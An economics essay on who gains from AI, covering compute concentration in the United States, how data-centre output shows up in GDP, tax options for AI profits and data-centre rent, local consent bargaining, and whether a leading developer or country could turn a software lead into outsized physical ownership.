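American job data through early 2026 show no difference between industries that are more and less exposed to language models. Esposito and Zhang point out that their model predicts this for a gradual improvement, but that we would also see it if AI had no effect on jobs. Two studies they cite did find 10% to 20% more new firms in industries where AI helps people start a business. Such firms can take a long time to matter for employment. In the computing era, firms that started in 1978 or later had 42% of American jobs by 1998.

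In this model, limited computing power makes the gains smaller, but it isn't what delays the new jobs. After 15 years, people's consumption is 8.0% higher if suppliers can easily add computing power and 5.7% higher if they can't. Expensive computing makes firms slower to replace workers and leaves fewer new products worth developing.

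## Which countries gain, and what their governments can tax

Most of the world's AI computing power is in the United States. According to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*, 72% of the computing power that chip makers have delivered since 2022 went there, and about 10% went to China, including chips made in China. Using the same data, 何 (2026) reports in *美國獨佔全球AI算力逾七成 加速拉大與中國差距* that the American share rose to 78% in the first half of 2026.

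Davidson and colleagues predicted that a software-only takeoff would favour the United States, while a physical build-out would also benefit its chip-making allies and eventually China and the Gulf states. The first part of the prediction fits the present well. Epoch AI estimates that five American companies owned 71% of the world's AI computing power at the end of 2025. In a chart by Poleg, updated in August 2026, the United States and China account for nearly all the computing used to train frontier models. But China's six leading AI firms earn only about a tenth of what OpenAI and Anthropic together earn from AI.

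Physical infrastructure involves more countries. TSMC, in Taiwan, makes almost every leading AI chip, according to Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026*. ASML, in the Netherlands, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and Japanese firms supply other equipment and materials. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the fast memory in AI chips, and Micron, in the United States, is the third large supplier. A shortage of memory limits China's AI chip production. Epoch AI expects China's Huawei to produce less than 4% as much AI computing power as Nvidia in 2026, and perhaps only 1% by 2028 if it can't get foreign memory. China builds power plants much faster than the United States does, but more electricity can't make up for a shortage of chips.

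Whether a build-out also spreads the data centres themselves is less clear. The Federal Reserve's *The Global Trade Effects of the AI Infrastructure Boom* (2026) gives the capacity of known AI computing clusters outside China, both existing and planned:

| Location | Share in July 2025 | Share in 2030, if companies build everything planned |
|---|---|---|
| United States | 83% | 54% |
| European Union | 5% | 3% |
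| Elsewhere, except China | 12% | 43% |

These plans would fit the prediction, but companies often abandon such plans, and the data cover only 10–20% of existing capacity. Deliveries since then have not matched the prediction, as the American share has risen during the largest build-out so far. Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* projects that China will own about 15% of global computing power in 2031, Europe 5% and the rest of the world outside the United States 11%, leaving 69% for the United States. DIGITIMES's *In US-China AI data center race, America's 118 GW capacity forecast* (2026) also projects a large American lead in data-centre capacity through 2030.

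So far, other countries have gained more from supplying American data centres than from hosting their own. In July 2025 the United States imported about $24 billion of servers, graphics chips and related parts, five times as much as in January 2023. The Federal Reserve's figures imply that Taiwan's share of those imports rose from 27% to 53%.

### How much of the spending becomes domestic output

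Import figures exaggerate what the exporting country earns, because its exports contain parts made in other countries. Economists therefore look at value added, which is what a producer sells minus what it buys from other producers. A country's gross domestic product (GDP) is the total value added inside its borders.

Suppose a data centre in Texas buys a server rack for $3.0 million, and four companies helped to make it. With invented numbers, in millions of dollars:

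| Company | Buys from the others | Sells for | Value added |
|---|---|---|---|
| South Korean memory maker | 0 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Taiwanese chip factory | 0.3 | 0.8 | 0.5 |
| American chip designer | 0.8 | 2.6 | 1.8 |
| Mexican assembler | 2.6 | 3.0 | 0.4 |

Mexico exports a $3.0 million rack but earns only $0.4 million from it. The American designer earns the most, $1.8 million, without handling the rack. In the American national accounts, investment rises by $3.0 million, imports offset this, and the designer's $1.8 million should appear as net exports. If the designer books that profit in a foreign subsidiary, or statisticians miss it, American GDP doesn't rise.

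Carpinelli, Natoli and Taboga (2026) made this kind of calculation for the first three quarters of 2025 in *Artificial Intelligence and the US Economy*. In the first quarter, investment in computers, related equipment and software added more than 1 percentage point to American growth before they subtracted imports, and almost 0.3 points after. The contribution after imports was 0.6 points in the second quarter and 0.2 points in the third. On average, the contribution after imports was about 20% of growth. They cite a similar calculation by the research firm Evercore ISI, which put the share of growth at 70% for the first half of the year without subtracting imports. All of these figures include ordinary computers and software, and they may miss some of the profit that American chip designers earn on hardware made abroad.

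Much more of the income from running a data centre stays in the country that hosts it, at least in the accounts. Carpinelli and colleagues estimate that a rack of 72 Nvidia chips costs $4.5 million to install, with $3.0 million for the rack itself and the rest for land, a building, electrical equipment and cooling. In October 2025, cloud companies listed such racks at $6.6–10.1 million a year, and running one cost about $0.2 million. At those prices, a fully rented rack adds more value in its first year than it cost to install.

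GDP measures production within a country, though, and a foreign owner can take the profit home. If an American cloud company runs a data centre in Malaysia, the value added counts towards Malaysian GDP, but most of it may be American income. Malaysia keeps the wages, the payments to local suppliers and any tax it collects.

### Where a company can book its profit

Suppose a British hospital pays $100 for AI from the Irish subsidiary of an American developer. The subsidiary spends $40 on computing and sends the other $60 to its parent company as a licence fee for the model. Neither the British nor the Irish government has any profit to tax. The $60 is recorded as income wherever the parent company keeps its intellectual property, and the company can change that location with a contract.

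A data centre is harder to move. Its land, building and grid connection stay where they are, even if the owner builds the next one in another country. The owner could ship the chips abroad, but they would earn nothing until they reached another site with power. A host country can therefore tax the same $60 much more easily if it is rent on a scarce site than if it is profit on a model.

AI developers currently have little profit to book in any country, while Nvidia has a great deal. The United States is in a strong position in either case because Nvidia and the leading developers are both based there.

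### A simulation with mobile profits

*Simulating a Post-Automation Economy* (Wossnig, 2026) tests which taxes would capture the gain from AI if the lasting surplus were profit on models. The simulated country has a government, companies, 2,000 households and links to the rest of the world. Robots work alongside people in routine jobs, and AI computing does so in cognitive jobs. Competition drives the return on robots and computing towards zero, but the foreign owner of the AI model keeps charging a markup, which leaves the country as a licence fee. The markup equals a quarter of the value added in cognitive work, or about 13% of the country's output.

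Companies can deduct that fee from their taxable profit, so ordinary corporate tax misses it:

| Policy | Revenue from companies and capital, % of output | Share of the country's capital that foreigners end up owning |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary taxes only | 0.0 | 69% |
| 15% tax on income from robots | 1.5 | 64% |
| 10% levy on AI revenue | 3.7 | 51% |
| 30% tax on licence fees leaving the country, paid out to residents | 4.0 | 40% |
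| Robot tax and AI levy together | 5.2 | 48% |

Moving the servers abroad barely changes what the levy collects, because the levy depends on sales to local customers. But when the model's owner can shift profit on paper to a low-tax country, revenue under the strongest combination of taxes falls from about 7.6% of output to 5.3%. If the owner responds to the levy by offering less AI, output drops to around four fifths of its untaxed level.

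When the owner lives in the country, as in the American case, the profit stays there and wealth becomes more unequal, but the government can collect some of it with a wealth tax. Competition from open-weight models would shrink the profit in both cases, so customers would gain and any government would have less to tax.

The ranking of these taxes depends mostly on the starting assumptions. A tax on computing can't raise much in a model where computing earns no lasting profit. Wossnig acknowledges that the size of the markup is also an assumption, because the leading developers were still losing money. The ownership figures assume that the foreign owner spends all of its licence fees on local assets. If it took the fees home as goods instead, its ownership share would fall to zero, though the country would also invest and produce less.

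Recent prices contradict the assumption that competition has already removed the profit on computing. A $4.5 million rack that lasts five years has to bring in about $1.4 million a year to cover its running costs and a 10% return. A rack drawing 150 to 180 kilowatts would earn roughly that much at CoreWeave's average price in the third quarter of 2026, but $3.0–4.5 million a year at the price of CoreWeave's new contracts. Data-centre vacancies were still shrinking in late November, according to *AI data centers are taking over new capacity* (Cawley, 2026).

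Wossnig's assumption is about a mature market, so today's shortage can't refute it. It could well come true after a software-only takeoff that ended with one dominant developer and plenty of chips. In a physically constrained takeoff, the opposite assumption is more plausible while construction lags behind demand. A tax on data centres would then raise far more than in the simulation.

### What each tax would collect

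Suppose a country's residents spend $100 billion a year on AI, and all the data centres that serve them are inside its borders. In the software case, the developer makes $60 billion of profit, data-centre owners earn $5 billion of rent and the owners of land and grid connections earn $2 billion. In the physical case, those amounts are $5 billion, $45 billion and $15 billion. The remaining money covers ordinary costs. These numbers are invented, but they make it possible to compare the options, in billions of dollars a year:

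| Tax or public claim | Software case | Physical case |
|---|---|---|
| 25% tax on the developer's profit, if booked in the country | 15.0 | 1.3 |
| The same tax, if the profit is booked abroad | 0 | 0 |
| 25% tax on data-centre owners' rent | 1.3 | 11.3 |
| 25% tax on the rent of land and grid connections | 0.5 | 3.8 |
| 3% levy on AI sales | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 10% public shareholding in the developer | 6.0 | 0.5 |
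| 10% public shareholding in the data-centre owners | 0.5 | 4.5 |

A levy on sales is the safest choice for a government that doesn't know which case it will face. Amodei has suggested one of about 3%, according to Wossnig. But developers would pay the same rate whether or not they made a profit. The United States has also threatened tariffs against countries that tax its technology companies' revenue, and Canada repealed its digital services tax under such pressure.

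A government could tax data centres with a fixed charge per megawatt, which companies could not reduce by moving profits to other countries. If the charge is too high, companies will build elsewhere. Taxing land does not reduce its supply, so a tax on the extra rent that a site earns from its grid connection would discourage little investment, provided it left enough reward for whoever paid for the connection.

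A fixed tax on tokens would take a larger share of the price as better software made them cheaper. Suppose a million tokens sell for $10 and the tax on them is 30 cents, or 3%. If the price falls to $1, the tax is 30% of it, and if the price falls to 20 cents, the tax is more than the price. Where a shortage of chips keeps prices high, the tax stays close to 3%. Dave Friedman, a critic whom Wossnig discusses, also says that developers decide what counts as a token, so they could cut their tax bill by putting more text into each one.

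A government that owns shares in a company has a claim on its profit wherever the company books it. But at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, a tenth of Anthropic would cost $150 billion, and a government that pays the market price gains only if the company does better than investors expect. A country with something a developer badly needs, such as a site with electric power, could ask for shares in exchange.

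Governments also have to replace the taxes they now collect on wages. In the model of *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, wages rise at first and can later collapse, so wage tax revenue could look healthy until shortly before it fell. Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood find in *Public Finance in the Age of AI* that if AI displaces labour, taxes on consumption may have to bring in most of the revenue. This would suit a country that imports its AI, since it can tax local buyers wherever the seller is.

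Later, AI systems might use a growing share of resources, for example to build more data centres and robots. Human consumption would then be too small a tax base, and governments would have to tax the AI systems directly. Korinek and Lockwood compare this to harvesting a forest, where taking more now leaves less to grow. The best tax rate therefore depends on how much people care about the future.

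### Towns that can say no

Local communities can also claim part of the gain, because many data centres need their consent. According to Compute Forecast's *US Midterms 2026, Part 1* (2026), new data centres have faced greater political risks since the American elections of November 2026, because AI's demand for power, local opposition and Democratic control are affecting project approvals and investment.

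AIAIAI.FYI's *AI data center map* (2026) lists 96 large sites in operation or under construction, and eight projects that local people or courts have contested, blocked or had cancelled. The eight don't include any project that a company dropped before announcing it. The site cites a March Gallup poll in which 71% of Americans opposed an AI data centre in their area, and a summer Pew survey in which 54% called data centres mostly bad for the environment, up from 39% in January.

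A town could charge a lot for agreeing to host a data centre. If a data centre earns $20 million per megawatt each year, a 100-megawatt one brings in $2 billion a year, so each month of delay postpones about $167 million of revenue. A town of 10,000 people could ask for $10 million a year, which is $1,000 per resident but only 0.5% of the data centre's revenue. But if three similar towns would accept $2 million, the first will have trouble getting more. Each time a town refuses, the towns still willing can negotiate for more.

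Loudoun County in Northern Virginia already raises hundreds of millions of dollars a year by taxing the computer equipment in its data centres. But many American states compete for data centres by exempting such equipment from sales tax.

A town that votes to ban data centers gets no money from them, though it avoids the noise and the strain on its water supply. The income may then go abroad. AGSI's *The U.S. Data Center Struggle and the Gulf Offer* reports that American technology companies are considering moving some of their computing offshore, and that Saudi Arabia and the United Arab Emirates hope to host it. In a software-only takeoff, towns would have much less bargaining power, because developers could make progress without new sites.

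### Countries with neither developers nor data centres

People in nearly 150 countries use AI, but the United States and China control most of the infrastructure, according to GZERO Media's *AI is global, but its powerhouses aren’t* (2026). Most of these countries will gain mainly as customers. If users in a country spend $1 billion on imported AI that they value at $5 billion, they are $4 billion better off, although no local company earns a profit from it.

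How much a country gains from AI depends on prices. After a software-only takeoff with several competing developers, or with good open-weight models, even poor countries could get capable AI cheaply. A single dominant developer could charge them much more. In a physically constrained takeoff, poor countries would have to bid against American companies for scarce computing power, and many would be outbid. Countries that export copper or other materials for data centres and power grids might earn more, but only if few others could supply the same materials.

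Some countries could also lose income they have now. Suppose the country in the example earns $10 billion a year from call centres and office work for foreign companies, and loses half of that business to AI. The lost $5 billion is more than its users gain, so the country would be worse off unless the workers found other jobs that paid nearly as well. Its government could tax the imported AI, but a 3% levy on $1 billion of sales would raise only $30 million.

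## Whether an early software lead turns into ownership of physical assets

In the "bumpy" scenario described earlier, a software-only takeoff fades after a thousandfold gain in effective compute, and a slower takeoff limited by physical infrastructure follows. Davidson and colleagues estimate that a gain of that size has recently improved models about as much as the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4. Much more capable AI would not arrive until new chips, factories and power plants were built, but the later growth could still be enormous. Setting aside obstacles such as regulation, they estimate about a 75% chance that progress eventually accelerates if AI improves chip technology as well as software, and about a 90% chance if robots also build the chip factories.

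The developer that led the surge would enter the slower phase with the best model but perhaps few physical assets. If it came to own the new factories and data centres, it would also collect the income that would otherwise go to other owners.

The leader in software might not have long to acquire physical assets. If efficiency doubled every two weeks, a thousandfold gain would take about 20 weeks, and a rival three months behind would catch up three months after that. The leader would therefore have less than eight months from the start of the surge to gain something lasting. That is too little time to build a chip factory, so it would have to rely mostly on purchases, contracts and share sales.

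### Ways to turn a lead into assets

Retained profit is the slowest source of money. Tully reports that Anthropic had about $3.45 billion left in the first half of 2026 after paying for its operations and equipment. Its stock-market listing in November raised a record $81.3 billion, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026), and sales of further shares apparently brought the total to the $94 billion given earlier. Anthropic would have needed almost 12 years to save $81.3 billion at its early 2026 rate. Google's other businesses, by contrast, paid for most of its roughly $91 billion of capital spending in 2025.

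Selling shares raises money faster than waiting for profits, because investors pay now for profits they expect later. Oreskovic (2026), in *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 per share*, reports that Anthropic's shares sold above the expected price range. At its valuation of $1.5 trillion, Anthropic can raise $100 billion by selling less than 7% of itself, whereas it would have to sell a third if it were worth $300 billion. A software lead that impresses investors therefore lets the leader finance physical assets by giving up less ownership than its rivals would, even before it earns any profit.

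Anthropic's founders also don't have to give up control. According to the firm's *Amendment No. 3 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), a company they own holds 50.1% of the votes on most matters, and an independent trust chooses a majority of the board. Investors who pay for Anthropic's expansion get a share of its profit but little say in how it uses the assets.

Long contracts let a developer use assets without buying them. Forlini reports that under a programme called Anthropic Direct, partners secure the land, power and buildings and run the data centres, and Anthropic will pay $125.2 billion in rent over five years. The aim, according to the prospectus as quoted by Global Data Center Hub, is to secure data-centre space early "while deferring larger accelerator investments". This locks in the sites, which are slow to build, and lets Anthropic choose the accelerators, or chips,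 later. But a tenant usually doesn't benefit if the site becomes more valuable after the lease ends.

Reports differ on how much Anthropic will own. Tully says it will buy the chips outright in some cases, while Global Data Center Hub describes the programme as leasing them. The prospectus says that capital spending and other commitments, including leases, will make up a growing share of its computing investment, so both could be right.

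A developer could save a lot of money by owning chips instead of renting them. 22V Research (2026), an investment research firm, puts recent deals for finished computing capacity at about $16 million per megawatt a year, compared with $2 million for a building that has power but no chips. At the $3.0 million per rack given earlier, chips cost about $5 million per megawatt a year, assuming they last five years and have to earn a 10% return. Adding the building and running costs brings the total to about half the price of renting. The newest chips probably cost more, and the developer would bear the loss if they became obsolete early.

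Developers can also design their own chips, as Google does. In October 2025, OpenAI and Broadcom announced plans for 10 gigawatts of chips that OpenAI would design. The same month, AMD agreed to let OpenAI acquire up to 160 million AMD shares, about a tenth of the company, for almost nothing if OpenAI buys enough AMD chips and AMD's share price reaches certain targets. OpenAI could then earn part of the profit on the chips it pays for. But developers that design their own chips still need factories to make them, and most chip designers depend on TSMC for this. Similarly, a developer with an excellent robot design would still need motors, metals and assembly lines.

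### Buying the incumbents

The most direct way to acquire physical assets is to buy the company that owns them. In December 2025, Google's parent company agreed to buy Intersect, which develops power plants and data-centre sites, for $4.75 billion plus assumed debt.

But buying an asset doesn't automatically capture its rent. If everyone expects a chip factory to earn high profits for ten years, the sale price will include those profits, and the sellers will collect them upfront. The buyer gains only if it can run the factory better, knows something the sellers don't, or can accept a lower return. An asset that earns $10 billion a year forever is worth $100 billion to a buyer that needs a 10% return and $200 billion to one that needs 5%. If only one developer can accept 5%, it can win with a bid just above $100 billion. If two can, they will bid the price up towards $200 billion, and the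 sellers will collect most of the difference.

*The Political-Economic Risks of AI* (Carvalho, 2025), an Oxford essay, considers what could happen if AI matches people at most cognitive work. It describes an "AI black hole" that absorbs much of the world economy, and cheap capital is central to its argument. In this scenario, governments that fear falling behind China exempt AI developers from rules on land, energy and data, help to finance them and limit competition among them. The developers can then borrow more cheaply than other companies and buy up land, energy suppliers, chip makers and firms that sell AI applications. They can also take profit from companies they don't own by raising prices, because a firm that has dismissed its staff and reorganised around AI can't easily refuse to pay.

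Carvalho presents this as an unlikely worst case, which requires that rivals can't easily copy the leading models. If they can, he expects the profit to go to companies that build on AI, as the internet's profits went to Google, Facebook and Amazon rather than Cisco, which supplied much of the internet's equipment. Developers today can raise capital cheaply without much government help, but close rivals want to buy the same assets.

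### How fast factories and robots could multiply

The value of early ownership depends on how quickly physical assets can be used to make more of themselves. *The Industrial Explosion*, a rough 2025 research note by Davidson and Hadshar, describes three stages of physical growth.

AI-driven industrial growth would begin with AI directing human workers, for example by watching through their phones and advising them in real time. By one estimate, this could raise physical output about tenfold. Workers might become twice as productive and firms three times as productive, and the number of manual workers might double as office workers lost their jobs and took up manual work. Next, robots would replace the workers and build more robots and factories. Eventually, very small machines would build almost anything.

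AI could start directing human workers soon after a software surge, because this needs no new robots. But it needs existing factories and people willing to work in them, so the developer would probably have to share the gain with the factory owners and perhaps with the workers.

Davidson and Hadshar estimate in two ways how fast robots and factories could double once no human labour is needed:

- American manufacturers produced about $2.6 trillion of value in 2022 with $5.4 trillion of physical capital, so they produce the value of their own equipment in about two years. Better management by AI might reduce that to a year or less.
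- A humanoid robot that costs $100,000 and works day and night might do $240,000 of work a year, which would pay for it in five months. The need to build new factories quickly lengthens the doubling time to one or two years, and cheap AI labour shortens it again to about one.

Both estimates are uncertain. The calculation from American manufacturing treats cars and medicines as if they could become new factories. The world's stock of industrial robots last took six years to double, and according to another part of the same note, the first doublings would probably take "a few years".

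The stock of robots could grow faster as robots became cheaper to make. Based on the history of other industries, Davidson and Hadshar expect the stock to double between one and five times before the doubling time halves. If it halves after every three doublings, and the first three take a year each, the next three take six months each and the three after that take three months each. The stock would then be 512 times as large after five and a quarter years.

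Davidson and Hadshar suggest that the time machines take to double in number might eventually fall to days or weeks, because fruit fly populations can double in days and rat populations in about six weeks. Some readers thought this too cautious, since evolution may not have found the fastest possible design. A more serious problem with the estimate is that every necessary type of machine has to multiply. If robots double every month but chip-making equipment takes two years, the owner of that equipment can slow everyone else's growth and demand payment for speeding it up.

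### One owner outgrowing the rest

Imagine a company that produces 2% of world output, or about $2.4 trillion a year. That is 35 times Anthropic's annualized revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The rest of the world grows 5% a year, and the table shows the company's share of world output in three cases:

| Year | Company doubles every year | Company grows 50% a year | Company doubles every year, and so does everyone else after year 3 |
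|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2% | 2% | 2% |
| 3 | 12% | 6% | 12% |
| 5 | 34% | 11% | 12% |
| 7 | 65% | 20% | 12% |
| 10 | 93% | 42% | 12% |

If the company doubles in size every year, it produces half of world output after about six years. If suppliers raise their prices so much that it can grow only 50% a year, this takes almost eleven years. If rivals match its growth rate after three years, its share stops rising. The length of the lead therefore matters at least as much as the company's initial size.

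The example leaves out several things that would probably reduce the company's share. Its products would become cheaper as it made more of them, so its share of the world's income would grow more slowly than its share of the quantity produced. A company growing that fast would buy a lot from others, so its suppliers would grow much faster than 5%. It might also run short of land, minerals or permits.

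The example also measures the company's total output, but what its original owners gain depends on how much of the company they still own. Suppose the company pays for its growth by selling new shares each year that give the buyers 10% of the company. After seven years the original owners hold 48%, so they have a claim on 31% of world output instead of 65%. A pension fund that bought some of those shares would gain too.

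### How a country could outgrow the others

Tom Davidson applies similar reasoning to countries in Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025). He argues that the country leading in AI could end up with nearly all of the world's output without conquering anyone. At present a larger economy doesn't necessarily grow faster. But if output could pay for more AI and robots, which replace workers, growth might speed up as an economy got larger. Davidson illustrates this with the formula

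output after t years = Y₀ ÷ (1 − k × Y₀ × t)

where Y₀ is the initial output and k sets the speed. The growth rate is then proportional to the size of the economy. Take two economies of 60 and 40, with k at 0.001, so that they grow at first by 6% and 4% a year. After 15 years their outputs are 600 and 100, and the larger one's share has risen from 60% to 86%.

Trade weakens this argument, because countries that trade freely grow more like one economy. The United States produces about a quarter of world output, so the other countries could trade with each other and outgrow it. Davidson replies that Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during the industrial revolution, and that a similar change could raise the American share to about 70%. The United States and its allies together already produce more than half.

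No country can make everything it needs. The United States, for example, would need time to replace ASML's lithography machines. Davidson thinks a leader could accept a temporary loss of output, reduce trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading unless it gets better terms. Members of a winning group might also fear that some of them would later outgrow the others in the same way, though a shared ideology or binding agreements could reassure them.

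Davidson finds the spread of technology a much stronger objection. Other countries can copy what the leader had to invent, and most of the world's factories and manual workers are outside the United States. He imagines American AI instructing workers in German factories to build better robots. Whether the American developers or the German companies kept most of the gain, the robots would be in Germany and could build more robots there. To prevent this, the American government would have to stop its own companies from making profitable sales.

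A comment in the forum discussion of *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world* argues that once AI systems do all the research, no human researchers will be left to leak secrets. It concludes that even a small country with a large enough head start could outgrow the rest, provided that nobody attacked it or cut off its trade. Having no human researchers may protect research, but customers can still learn how a robot works by taking it apart.

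Davidson considers it unlikely but plausible that a single company could outgrow the world. It would need a monopoly on frontier AI, and then more physical capital than everyone else combined. He puts the world's productive capital at about $400 trillion. A company that acquired $1 trillion would pass that total in nine months if its capital doubled every month, or in almost nine years if it doubled every year. He now considers the faster growth more plausible than he did when he first wrote, because he thinks the software surge would produce AI far better at inventing new machines.

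### What suppliers, governments and rivals can do

Suppliers can act before a developer is able to replace them. They can raise their prices, as in the 50% column above, but charging too much gives the developer more reason to build its own equipment. They can also supply its lagging competitors. A chip maker has more bargaining power with five customers than with one, so it has good reason to keep those competitors in business.

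Owning shares in the leading developer is probably a supplier's best protection. Suppose a supplier expects to lose $50 billion of future profit if the developer starts making its own equipment, and the developer's value would rise by $500 billion. A 10% stake would offset the loss. Google and Amazon's mostly non-voting stakes in Anthropic protect their income in this way, but neither company could use its stake to stop Anthropic from replacing it as a supplier.

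Governments can block purchases and sales. Nvidia gave up its $40 billion bid for the chip designer Arm in 2022 after regulators in several countries objected. The Dutch government took control of important decisions at the Chinese-owned chip maker Nexperia in 2025, though it suspended the order within two months. A government can also become an owner, as the United States did when it took about 10% of Intel, also in 2025. If a developer were about to control much of a country's industry, and with it the capacity to make weapons, nationalisation would be a real possibility. A government that depended on the developer's AI for its own services might find this harder.

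Finally, slow construction gives rivals time to catch up. If a developer began a two-year data-centre project at the peak of its lead, several others could have equally good models by the time the data centre opened. The developer would own a useful data centre but no longer have a better model. To keep growing faster than everyone else, it would have to start with so many of the scarce sites, chips or factories that rivals couldn't buy equivalents.

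Rivals that are better at building could even overtake the software leader. On Forethought's podcast, Davidson and MacAskill discuss whether authoritarian countries could be slower to develop advanced AI but still come to dominate industry. If China's developers were only a few months behind when software progress slowed, China might gain more from faster construction than it lost from weaker models, provided it could make or buy enough chips.
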